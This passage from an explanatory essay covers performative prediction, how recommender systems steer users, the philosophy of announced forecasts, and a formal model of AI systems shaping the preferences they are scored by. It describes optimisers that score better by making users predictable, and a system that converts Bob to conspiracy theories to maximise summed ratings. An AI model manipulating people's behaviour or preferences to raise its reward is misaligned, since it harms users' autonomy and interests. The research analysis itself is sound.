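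A perfect forecaster who left Omar alone would predict 30 per cent and have an error of 0.21, which is worse than either the stable or the optimal model. So a system's accuracy can't show that it has left people alone, and may come partly from influencing them.

These results depend on how strongly promotion works. If it were much weaker, so that Omar's chance of picking A were 0.3 + 0.1*θ*, the stable setting would be about 0.33 and the optimal one about 0.31. An optimiser would then promote true crime slightly less than retraining does. Omar is hardest to predict when his chances are even, and weak promotion can only move him towards that point, while strong promotion can move him past it. Minimising squared error favours predictable behaviour, and sometimes the easiest way to get it is to leave an existing habit alone.

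### When retraining settles down

Retraining reached a stable point in Omar's case, but it doesn't always. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it will if

*ε < γ/β*

The sensitivity *ε* measures how much people's behaviour shifts for a given change in the model's settings. The strong convexity *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards away from the best settings. The smoothness *β* limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and so how far it can move the best settings. In words, people must react weakly enough to a new model that the disturbance from retraining is smaller than the correction it makes.

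Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most *εβ/γ*. For squared error in Omar's example, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the condition is that *ε* is below 1. Here *ε* is 0.6, and the distance from 0.75 shrinks by exactly that factor each round, from 0.45 to 0.27 to 0.162.

The theorem needs all of its assumptions, and some are demanding. Dostoevsky's underground man would break the one about sensitivity. Imagine a user who picks A whenever the model gives it a chance of one half or less, and refuses it whenever the model predicts more. No single prediction is stable for him, and a company that retrained on its latest records would predict 0, then 1, then 0 again, for ever. (He need not hear the prediction for this to happen, as long as the app acts on it. Announcing it to him raises further problems.)

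A threshold can also make more than one prediction stable. Suppose the app promotes true crime at full strength when *θ* is above 0.5 and otherwise not at all. Omar picks it 90 per cent of the time when it is promoted and 30 per cent when it is not. Both 0.90 and 0.30 are then stable, and the company ends up with whichever is on the same side of the threshold as its first guess. A company that first guessed 0.6 would conclude from good data that Omar loves true crime. Real systems often have thresholds. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, which makes the pupils' outcomes jump at that point. A feed with ten places has a similar cutoff between the tenth item and the eleventh.

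The basic theory also assumes that people have no memory. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that, in the theory, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first anyone had used, so Omar goes back to 30 per cent on the evening the promotion stops. The theory can therefore describe a person whose choices an app steers, but not one who acquires a lasting taste for true crime. Nor can it describe one who keeps following the accounts that a ranked feed led him to, as people did in the experiment on X. Researchers have developed versions in which behaviour depends on earlier models as well as the current one.

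### New results on stability

Two papers from 2026 revise what is known about when a company can expect to reach a stable model. Retraining can fail when *εβ/γ* is above 1, which left open whether a better method would work. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an approximately stable model becomes PPAD-complete almost as soon as the ratio passes 1, even with squared error and a response as simple as Omar's straight line. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which computer scientists don't expect a fast method to exist. How far past 1 the difficulty starts depends on how exact an answer the company wants. The difficulty also depends on the model having many settings, since with a single setting and a continuous response the company can find the stable point by repeatedly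 halving the range.

Farina and Perdomo avoided this problem by letting the company keep a collection of models and draw one at random for each prediction. Many standard learning methods have "no regret", meaning that over time their average loss becomes no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo proved that if the company draws at random from all the models such a method has produced, the mixture is stable, however people respond. For the contrary user, a company could retrain on all its past records instead of only the latest. Its predictions would gather around one half, he would pick A about half the time, and no fixed prediction would have done better on the records.

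They present this as good news because it helps to explain why common ways of updating models don't produce runaway feedback. It is less comforting for somebody worried about autonomy. Their theorem puts no limit on how strongly the models influence people, so a company can change its users' behaviour a great deal and still have records in which its predictions look as good as they could have been.

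### Learning and steering

There are two ways to reduce performative risk. A company can fit people's present behaviour better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or it can change their behaviour into something easier to predict, which they call steering. If the current model is *φ* and the company is considering *θ*, then

*PR(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)]*

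The first term measures how well the new model fits the existing data. The bracket is what the company gains or loses because the new model changes the data.

Suppose the company has settled at 0.75 and an engineer suggests setting *θ* to 1. On existing records, a prediction of 1 has an error of 0.25, because Omar chose something else on a quarter of evenings. The current model's error is 0.1875, so the proposal looks worse. But if the company tries the new setting on a random group of users like Omar, they change their behaviour and the error is 0.10. Steering has reduced the error by 0.15, so the proposal now has a lower error than the current model.

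In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) call these two approaches ex-ante and ex-post optimisation, and list randomised experiments as one way of doing the second. Engineers have good reasons to trust live tests more than old records, but a company that keeps whichever model tests best may end up steering its users without anyone having proposed it.

Few platforms earn money from accuracy itself. Hardt and colleagues point out that the same distinction applies to other objectives, so a live test that counted views of true crime would also favour full promotion. But some companies do sell predictions. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, mention a Google service that predicts which website visitors will buy something in the next seven days, and a Facebook service that let advertisers target people by their expected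 behaviour. The law professor Frank Pasquale worried that once Facebook had made such a prediction, it had a financial interest in making it come true.

Shmueli and Tafti use a hypothetical example to show how a company could deliberately change people's behaviour to match its predictions. A ride-sharing platform wants to sell an insurer forecasts of which drivers are risky, measured by how much they use the app while driving. It gives the insurer forecasts for a sample of drivers a week ahead. During that week, it sends more notifications to the drivers it marked as risky and fewer to the others, until each driver's behaviour matches the forecast. The insurer sees that the forecasts were accurate and buys the product, but some drivers have become more dangerous. The forecasts may also be less accurate later, for drivers whose behaviour the platform hasn't been influencing. Shmueli and Tafti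 don't offer evidence that any platform has done this.

### Russell's warning

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the broader claim that the solution for an algorithm designed to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", since a predictable user can be given items that he is likely to click on. People assume instead that such an algorithm will learn to show users what they like. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage, calls the claim bold and surprising, and asks what supports it.

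The mathematics supports part of this claim. Omar's case confirms that an optimiser can score better by making someone more predictable. An example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper suggests how this might widen differences between groups. It involves two kinds of people, one more likely than not to produce some outcome and the other less likely, and a model whose predictions push each kind further in the direction it already leans. If the two groups would choose a partisan video 70 and 30 per cent of the time without any influence, then under moderate influence (*ε* = 0.2) the stable model moves them to 75 and 25 per cent, and the optimal one to about 77 and 23.

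Russell's claim goes further than this. It concerns clicks, and predictability helps to get clicks only if the user predictably clicks on something. Someone who never opens the app is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to the company. Russell also assumes that the optimiser takes its own effects on people into account. A model that a company simply retrains on recent records does not, but live tests and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, can both bring those effects into the optimisation. According to Shmueli and Tafti, several large platforms use reinforcement learning for recommendations or notifications.

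The last and most important difference is that Russell says preferences change, while the mathematics describes only behaviour. Omar may like comedy as much as ever and watch true crime because it is at the top of the screen. It takes experiments to find out whether feeds make people's tastes more extreme, and those on political feeds have mostly found small effects or none. Russell is right that the incentive can exist, but nobody has shown that it has had the effect he describes on a large scale.

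### Measuring the power to steer

A company can gain from steering only if it can move people. Hardt and colleagues call this ability performative power. They define it as the largest average change in people's behaviour that a firm could cause by any action open to it:

*P = the maximum, over the firm's possible actions f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)*

Here *z(u)* is what user *u* does now, and *z_f(u)* is what the same user would do if the firm took action *f*. If the outcome is Omar's chance of picking true crime and the app's promotion level is now 0.75, full promotion would raise his chance by 15 percentage points and no promotion would lower it by 45. The app's performative power over him is the larger of these changes, 45 points.

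The definition covers what a firm could do, whether or not the firm does it, so it is a natural measure of the dependence on somebody else's goodwill that worried Rubel, Castro and Pham. It does not measure whether a particular change would be good or bad for the person.

Hardt and colleagues proved that the extra benefit a firm can get from steering people, rather than only learning from current data, is at most a fixed multiple of its performative power. A firm with no such power has to treat people's behaviour as given, just as a small seller in a competitive market has to accept the going price. In a simplified market model, they also found that a monopoly's power is greatest when it can tailor its decisions to each individual, and that outside options reduce it. The power falls to zero with as few as two firms if their services are perfect substitutes. The model assumes that people compare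 the firms and pick whichever serves them better, but Ruth, who has years of viewing history in one app and a habit of opening it, is probably much less free to switch.

An investigator can sometimes estimate performative power without running an experiment. Hardt and colleagues propose using the jumps that occur when a small difference in score moves an item to a different place on the screen. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment on online search. Their case was the European Commission's action against Google, which led to a €2.42 billion fine in 2017 for favouring the company's own shopping comparison service. The researchers built a browser extension that randomly rearranged results before the page appeared, with a delay too short to notice. Over five months, they recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people during their normal searches, nearly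 all on Google.

People clicked on the top result 43 per cent of the time when it stayed in place and 24 per cent of the time when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. Advertisements and shopping boxes made the effect larger. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, which were only 3.2 per cent of the total, the boxes, advertisements and a drop of one place together reduced the top result's clicks by 66 per cent.

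Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that every ranking they tested was close to performatively stable. A search engine that judged its rankings by which result people clicked most would have found all of them confirmed, including those the researchers had shuffled. The original ranking did contain information, because the result Google had ranked first got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were moved there, but finding this out requires comparing different rankings.

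These figures are a lower bound, since the researchers tried only small changes and Google could make larger ones. The participants may not be typical, because the researchers knew them or contacted them personally, but the Commission had reported a similar effect for a drop of two places in Britain. The researchers also assumed that rearranging one search doesn't affect how the person behaves in the next, so the experiment can't detect changes in habits or tastes.

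Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a rival shopping site to illustrate what such a number could mean. Suppose 80 per cent of the site's visitors from search engines come through Google, the site is in the top two results for 70 per cent of those visits, and demotion would reduce its clicks there by about 53 per cent (a little less than the 66 per cent measured for first place). Google could redirect roughly 30 per cent of the site's search traffic. Most of those inputs are assumptions, but an investigator could replace them with real figures.

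Many people click on the first search result because they trust the search engine to have put the best one there, and this saves them time. A large effect of position therefore doesn't in itself wrong them. But the company relies on their trust whenever it changes the order for reasons of its own.

### What remains unsettled

Researchers still disagree about what to do when a prediction is performative. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes two positions that Khosrowi distinguishes. On the mitigation view, modellers should anticipate how people will respond and correct for it, so that the prediction is accurate despite its effects. On the appraisal view, the effects may be good, and modellers should judge whether they are. Khosrowi finds neither view satisfactory. Mitigation may lose real benefits, for example if a hospital tried to cancel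 out the effect of a warning that led doctors to prevent a patient's readmission. Appraisal may let modellers' values shape a forecast so much that nobody has reason to believe it.

Relying on accuracy can be especially misleading in medicine. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors withdraw life-saving treatment as a result, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction.

Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a company can check whether a model is stable using that model's own data, but checking whether it is optimal would require knowing how people would respond to every alternative. The company usually has to estimate these responses, which introduces errors. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that records collected under a fixed, smoothly varying prediction rule may not be enough to recover the effect of the predictions, but that adding some randomness to the rule can make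 this possible.

They also admit that their framework leaves out what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect, in which classifying people changes the categories themselves. If an app labels Omar a true-crime fan, he may start to think of himself as one, join others who do, and help change what being a true-crime fan involves, a change that no fixed *D(θ)* describes.

Omar's company could follow the mitigation view by estimating his unpromoted rate and no longer treating the extra 45 points as evidence of his taste. To follow the appraisal view, it would have to decide whether he is better off with more true crime, and whether to ask him before or after a year of watching it.

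## Can a person be told what they will choose?

Omar's app acted on its forecasts without telling him what they were. Suppose the company must now announce each forecast before he picks, and it tells him that he will watch true crime. Omar is in a contrary mood and picks comedy. If the company had forecast comedy, he would have picked true crime. While the mood lasts, no definite forecast the company announces to him can come true.

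The company can still forecast Omar's choice correctly if it keeps the forecast secret. An engineer who knows about the mood can write "comedy" on a slip of paper, put it in a drawer, and then tell Omar to expect true crime. Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011) describes a similar case in which Fred Schmidlap reads a scientist's book about his future and puts on socks of a different colour from the one in the book. Any prediction about his socks that Fred reads in advance will be false, but a psychologist could work out the colour and keep it secret.

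### Whether secrecy is enough

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argues that a contrary person can defeat even secret predictions. His chooser cares more about surprising the predictor than about which option he ends up with, knows what information the predictor has, and has time to work out what it implies. If it implied that he would pick true crime, he would work this out and pick comedy, making the prediction false. Scriven concludes that accurate information can't imply any prediction of this choice, so the predictor can't derive one to keep secret.

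In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson point out that this argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. Each has to work out what the other will calculate. Suppose, to simplify, that this takes at least one more step than the other carries out. If the predictor has *x* steps and the chooser has *y*, both can finish only if *x > y* and *y > x*, which is impossible. Whether the prediction succeeds therefore depends on which of them has more computing power. For any predictor there could be a chooser who escapes prediction, and for any chooser there could be a predictor who predicts him correctly, but it doesn't follow that one chooser could escape every predictor.

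Their reply seems right about secret forecasts. Ruth has neither her video app's data nor its computers, so she would struggle to calculate its forecast in order to defy it. But the reply doesn't apply to forecasts that the company announces, because someone who has heard the forecast doesn't need to calculate anything to defy it.

### Believing a forecast about oneself

Five years before Scriven, the British brain scientist Donald MacKay asked what happens if a person believes the forecast. In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), he supposed that the brain works like a machine and that a scientist could read it completely. Suppose the scientist deduces that Omar will pick true crime. If Omar came to believe this, his brain would change, and the scientist's description of it would be out of date. The scientist could instead look for a forecast that would be accurate if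 Omar believed it. But Omar wouldn't be mistaken to reject that forecast, because it is accurate only if he accepts it. MacKay concluded that until Omar decides, he can reject any forecast of his decision without being mistaken, even if onlookers can predict the decision correctly.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, object that MacKay counts a forecast as true only if it would stay true whether or not the person heard and believed it. By that standard, no statement about a future choice could be true, including the one on the engineer's slip. They are right that this account of truth is implausible, but MacKay still has a point about making decisions. Omar can plan around a forecast of rain, but while he is still deciding, he can't treat a forecast of his own decision as settled in the same way.

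We can imagine someone reading a true account of his own future. In *Actions, predictions, and books of life* (1968), Alvin Goldman describes a man who finds a book that contains his whole life. Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012) reprints a passage in which the man plans to prove an entry wrong, thinks its time has already passed, and turns back to check. He finds that he had the time wrong. The entry is for 3:21, which is still the time on the clock, and it states that he is reading that very sentence.

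Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book could exist in some universe, but every entry the man reads would have to remain true after he had read it. They call this a quirky exception. A company's forecasts can usually remain true more easily after people hear them, because most people aren't trying to refute them. If a waiter tells Ruth that she will order the fish, she may well order it because she likes fish.

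### Why the predictor fails

Let *P* be the forecast and *A* the person's action, where each is either 0 (comedy) or 1 (true crime). If the person hears the forecast, the action depends on it, so *A = f(P)*. The forecast comes true only if

*P = f(P)*

| How the person reacts | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|
| Picks true crime whatever the forecast | Only 1 |
| Always does what the forecast says | Both 0 and 1 |
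| Always does the opposite | None |

More knowledge doesn't help a predictor tell a person what they will choose if the person always does the opposite of what is announced. If everyone knows that a predictor who is stuck will announce 0, then everyone, including the predictor, knows that the person will pick 1. But the predictor still can't announce 1, because the person would then pick 0. Rummens and Cuypers explain this by the fact that the prediction is itself an event in the world, with its own effects. An observer outside the universe could predict everything in it, if its laws were deterministic, because the observer's conclusions would have no effect inside. Similarly, astronomers can predict where Jupiter will be because their calculations hardly affect its orbit.

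*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a machine that also does the opposite of what is predicted, a box that flashes green when given the prediction "red" and red when given the prediction "green". An engineer could easily build one in a deterministic world, which seems paradoxical because a predictor who knew the laws and the whole past should be able to predict the colour. Ismael replies that in a deterministic world only the total state of the world fixes the future, and nobody inside the world can have information about all of it. The predictor's forecast also affects what the box does.

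Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think the puzzle needs no such solution, because it is incoherent to say, "I correctly predict that you will have eggs tomorrow, and because you hear this you won't." Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, agrees that the situation is impossible but still asks what would stop a predictor who knew enough from getting the answer right. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, sets out and largely supports the view of Victor Gijsbers, who derives the puzzle from Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. This derivation fits Scriven's version, in which each side tries to calculate what the other will calculate. It fits the box less well, because a child who saw the prediction go in could say which light would flash.

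These philosophers disagree about laws of nature and the limits of computation, but none of them thinks a predictor could announce a correct forecast to a properly working box.

### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

A public forecast about a group can often be true even though everyone hears it and reacts. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper about election polls, proved that such a forecast exists if the reaction varies continuously with the forecast.

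Suppose a platform announces every Friday what share *q* of its users will choose true crime that night. Some users dislike following the crowd, so the share who then choose it is

*f(q) = 0.8 − 0.5q*

| Announced share | Share who choose true crime |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.533 | 0.533 |

The last forecast comes true because it already allows for people's reaction. To find it, the company solves *q = 0.8 − 0.5q*, which gives 1.5*q* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.533. (Omar's app reached its stable prediction by solving the same kind of equation through retraining, but he was reacting to the promotion and not to an announcement.)

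A solution exists for any continuous reaction. The actual share can't be below 0 or above 1, so it is at least as large as the announced share when *q* = 0 and no larger when *q* = 1. Because the reaction is continuous, the difference between the two shares changes without jumping, so it must be zero for some *q* from 0 to 1.

This is consistent with what happened with Omar, because a definite forecast about one person can only be 0 or 1. If the company could announce a probability instead, and Omar's chance of picking true crime varied with the announcement in the same way as the users' share does, the company could truthfully tell him that his chance was about 53 per cent. Scriven points out that a determined enough person could defeat this kind of forecast too, by changing how often he picks each option.

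The proof depends on continuity, and Scriven argues that voters' reactions may not be continuous. A poll at 49 per cent and a poll at 51 per cent name different winners, and some voters may react to who is winning rather than to the exact figure. Suppose 60 per cent of the platform's users would normally choose true crime, but a group making up 20 per cent of all users switches to comedy whenever the company forecasts a majority for true crime. Any forecast above 50 per cent then produces a share of 40 per cent, and any other forecast produces 60 per cent, so no forecast is correct. If the group that switched were only 5 per cent of users, a forecast of 55 per cent would be correct, because true crime would keep its majority.

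Even without a jump, a very steep reaction can make a correct forecast hard to find. Suppose the share falls in a straight line from 0.6 to 0.4 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51. A forecast of exactly 0.5 comes true, but a forecast of 0.505 produces a share of 0.45. The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but finding it may require the company to know people's reactions more precisely than it ever could.

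### Being predicted and being controlled

None of this shows that people have free will or that determinism is false. Ismael's box defeats every announced forecast, although its wiring is deterministic and nobody would call it free. Takács holds that the paradox refutes "scientific determinism", but that doctrine includes the claim that something inside the world could predict everything. Someone can reject that claim and still believe that the past and the laws of nature fix every choice.

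Rummens and Cuypers also deny that people have to be unpredictable to be free. A forecast doesn't control anyone until somebody uses it, so the engineer's slip has no effect on Omar while it stays in the drawer.

Rummens and Cuypers think people have what they call take-it-or-leave-it control over forecasts they know about. Most people aren't contrary by habit, but they may defy a forecast if they learn something that gives them a reason to. A person might refuse to go along with a forecast if he discovers that the forecaster means to manipulate him. Or he might learn that the forecast rests on some biological or social influence on his choices, and decide that he no longer wants to act on the desire that influence produces. This control is compatible with determinism, because the person's response to what he learns can itself have causes. Ismael's earlier chapter *The Paradox of Predictability*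 (2016) likewise argued that the ability to act contrary to what we are told we will do is a kind of freedom that determinism allows.

In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) rejects attempts to use the paradox to show that determinism leaves room for free will. But take-it-or-leave-it control has practical value whoever is right. Ruth benefits from being able to reject a forecast, whether or not the causes of her refusal go back to the beginning of the universe.

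### What disclosure restores

Ruth can use this control only over forecasts she knows about. When the video app showed her a dating subscription late at night, its model had predicted that she was unusually likely to click. She could have ignored the advert, but she couldn't have asked herself whether she wanted to be someone who clicks on such things at that hour, because she didn't know that the hour was part of the reason she was seeing it. The app would restore this control if it told her that people who scroll the way she is scrolling often subscribe late in the evening, and that this is why it is showing her the advert.

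Telling Ruth only the forecast might not be enough. Rummens and Cuypers's two reasons for defying a forecast depend on what the forecaster wants or where the forecast comes from. If the app told Ruth only that she was likely to click, she might take it for a harmless guess. The company should therefore tell her what it predicts, roughly what the prediction is based on, and what it is using the prediction for.

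A company can reveal a forecast by acting on it. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent looks at a man's driving record and refuses to cover him against collisions. The man can tell that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully as a result. A feed reveals much less. Ruth can see that a clip about knives is at the top of her screen, but not whether the app predicts she will watch for two minutes or two hours, or that it left out the Portuguese lesson.

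Scriven also considers a person who suspects that somebody has forecast their choice but doesn't know the forecast. If there are two options, they can toss a coin to decide, which leaves the predictor with an even chance of being right. Ruth could protect herself from her app this way, but she would have to choose her evening's viewing by coin toss, whereas if she knew the forecast, she could resist it and still choose for herself.

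Telling a person what she is predicted to choose doesn't guarantee that she will manage to choose otherwise. Rummens and Cuypers concede that whether a person can override an urge after learning about it is an empirical question about how brains work. Daniel may know that the betting company expects him to bet tonight and still do it.

### When telling someone is also steering

Disclosure is worrying because announcing a forecast can change what people do as much as a secret ranking can, and the forecast may fulfil itself. Suppose that 70 per cent of users choose true crime if the company forecasts a majority for it, and 30 per cent do if the company forecasts a minority. Either forecast, 70 or 30 per cent, would then come true, so the company would decide the outcome by choosing which one to announce. It couldn't defend its choice by saying the forecast was accurate, since the other one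 would have been accurate too. The same can happen with a single user who tends to go along with what he is told. If the app tells Omar that he will watch true crime again, he may decide there is no point in looking for anything else.

A company can also use forecasts to steer contrary people, such as Dostoevsky's underground man. If it wants them to go to bed, it can tell them that they will stay up. The announced forecast would be false, and the company would have relied on another forecast without disclosing it. Announcements restore people's control only if the company tells them the forecast it actually uses.

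But an honest company's forecast may stop being true once Ruth hears it. The simplest solution is to tell her what the company would have expected if it had said nothing. The app might tell her at ten o'clock that, without this message, it would expect her to watch until half past eleven, as she has on nine of the last ten evenings. If she then goes to bed, that doesn't show the forecast was false. The company also doesn't need to find a figure that will come true after people react to it. In the case where no announced forecast of the share choosing true crime could come true, it could still correctly report that 60 per cent would have chosen it without an announcement.

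A forecast in this form can still influence Ruth, who may find half past eleven discouraging or take it as permission. As with warnings, the company should use the same plain wording for everyone and let people turn these messages off. Few people would want to read a forecast for every clip, so it makes sense to provide most of them only on request. The case for giving a forecast without being asked is strongest when the company expects to profit from a choice the person may regret.

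The company influences Ruth by acting on its forecast, whether or not it tells her. Telling her would also influence her, but that is a good objection to disclosure only if she would otherwise be left alone. For example, a researcher who predicts her bedtime from a copy of her viewing history, and does nothing with the result, has little reason to tell her and some reason not to.

Daniel is a harder case, since his betting app may have a forecast that it ought not to act on. If the model predicts that he will ask to remove his lock this weekend, telling him so might make removing it feel inevitable, or remind him of betting when he had forgotten it. The company would do better to leave the lock on, send him no offers, and show him the forecast only if he asks what it knows about him.

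## Which preferences count when the system shapes them

We can judge a recommender or a chatbot by whether its users get what they want only if the system doesn't shape what they want. If Ruth praises her feed after a year of watching knife clips, she is judging it by a taste that the feed helped to create. A company can make its users more satisfied by changing their preferences to ones that are easier to serve, as well as by better serving the preferences they already have.

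Omar's app changed what he watched, though perhaps not his tastes. If his tastes had changed too, even his careful and honest answer might not settle whether the app had served him well.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set this problem out mathematically. Engineers usually describe what a system should achieve with a reward function, a rule that gives each action a score, and they assume that the rule stays the same. In this model the scores come from a person, and the person can change. The model has five parts:

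- *S* is the set of possible states of the world outside the person.
- *Θ* is the set of possible states of the person. Each state *θ* covers anything that affects how she scores an action, including her beliefs and her mood.
- *A* is the set of actions the system can take.
- *T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)* is the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from *θ* to *θ′*.
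- *R_θ(s, a, s′)* is the score that a person in state *θ* gives to action *a* when it takes the world from *s* to *s′*.

Here *θ* again stands for a person's state, not a model's settings. A plan runs for *H* steps. The person starts in state *θ₀*, is in *θ₁* one step later, and so on.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores the two actions very differently in the two states:

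| Action | Score from Bob as he is | Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

Bob currently wouldn't want the system to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later came to believe them. But if he did come to believe them, he would then want to see them even if he later stopped believing.

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, based on his state at that step. The natural Bob scores the first push at −100, and the converted Bob scores each later push at 100.

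| Steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for pushing every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him. It does so without misreading him, since the model assumes that the system knows his preferences in both states perfectly.

If Bob hated the idea so much that he scored the first push at −1,000, this would only delay the result, because pushing would still win over thirteen steps. Carroll and colleagues add that if the natural Bob may lower his score to block the conversion, the converted Bob may raise his to secure it, and the two could keep adjusting their scores indefinitely. Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which many philosophers and economists doubt.

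The sum can be higher with a change that the person opposes both before and after it happens. Suppose a woman scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, and being influenced once raises these scores to 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving her alone totals 15. Influencing her twice and then leaving her alone totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, although in both states she would rather the system had never influenced her.

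### The same numbers with a kinder story

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. After exercising, she has more energy and scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. She also wants the trainer to nudge her when she is tired on future evenings, although she knows she won't want it then.

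Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same numbers as Bob. A rule that uses only those numbers must recommend the same thing for both, yet most people would object to converting Bob and be far more willing to let the trainer nudge Diana. Education often follows the same pattern. A child who hates practising the violin may be glad at twenty that somebody made her do it, and a good teacher tries to bring about that change.

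One reply is that the model omits what distinguishes the two cases, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are mostly false. Carroll and colleagues accept that more information could separate them, but doubt that developers could build everything relevant into the scores of a system that influences people in thousands of ways. Their argument seems right about systems that learn only from ratings, but Bob and Diana can still differ morally in ways the ratings don't capture.

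### Eight rules for whose scores count

A third example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Its main character, whom Carroll and colleagues call Derek, wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores a system should maximise. If Bob, Derek and Diana start in their original states and the system plans several steps ahead (except under the myopic rule), the rules recommend the following:

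| Rule | Scores that count | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Push | Leave alone | Push |
| Final | The person's at the end | Push | Push until the last step | Push |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leave alone | Push | Leave alone |
| Natural-shift | Those the person would have given without the system | Leave alone | Push | Leave alone |
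| Constrained | Real-time, but only for plans that leave the person's development as it would have been | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Leave alone | Push | Leave alone |
| Privileged | Those of one state chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Improvement by every standard | Those of every state the person could reach | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

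The real-time rule is attractive because the person living through each moment scores it. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning roughly follow this rule, since each click comes from the user as she is when she clicks. The rule fails in the case of Bob's conversion.

The final rule assumes that people judge best in hindsight, but it lets the system change the preferences they judge by. Under this rule, a system would convert Bob even if it planned only one step ahead. It would have Derek live as a poet until the last step and then turn him back into the man who admires poets, so that he approves of a life he no longer leads. The usual training of chatbots on approval resembles this rule in one respect, because people rate a reply after it has affected them.

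The initial rule, which ignores all later scores, can lock people in, although developers might hope that it removes any reason to change them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company measures his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he drifts away. Measuring again every year may not help, because once Bob is locked in, he will keep saying that he likes things as they are. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and then encourages those ways of thinking. In Derek's case, the initial rule has the opposite effect, because the system satisfies his original ambition by making him someone who no longer has it.

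In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) considers lock-in a manageable risk if developers limit personalisation with safety constraints that apply to everyone. Such constraints might stop a chatbot from encouraging Charlie to harm himself, but they would do little for a user whose harmless interests stop developing.

The natural-shift rule lets a person's standards develop only as they would have without the system. This avoids locking Bob in, but it also means the system can't help anyone develop further. The rule also fails Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet and so keeps endorsing the push. The constrained rule prevents this by forbidding any plan that changes how the person would have developed, but that often leaves the system with nothing it is allowed to do.

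The privileged rule requires someone to decide which state of the person is the right one. Some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed using the judgements people would make if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. Nobody can observe a person in that state, so a developer would have to guess what those judgements would be. Even choosing the right state might not prevent a change like Derek's.

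The last rule allows a plan only if the person would rate it at least as good as doing nothing in every state they could reach. Among the permitted plans, the system picks one that it can't improve for one state without making it worse for another. This rule allows some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but would agree in every possible state that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. However, an objection in any single state blocks a plan. The natural Bob vetoes his conversion, which seems right, but the tired Diana also vetoes her exercise.

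Several of these rules also depend on what counts as doing nothing. Unlike a personal trainer, who can stay silent, a feed has to put something at the top of the screen. Researchers have compared feeds with chronological order, random items, another recommender and no platform at all, and a company that can choose its own baseline can make almost any feed look harmless.

These small examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often. The failures also aren't equally bad. If a company can't tell whether it is dealing with Bob or Diana, leaving someone on the sofa is usually safer than converting someone against his will. But companies sell some systems, such as language tutors, in order to change people, and a rule that forbids all contested change would make those systems useless.

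### How far ahead the system plans

The planning horizon is the number of steps over which a system adds up its score. Bob is safe from a system that plans only one or two steps, so a short horizon looks like a simple precaution. Early work on the problem focused on this idea.

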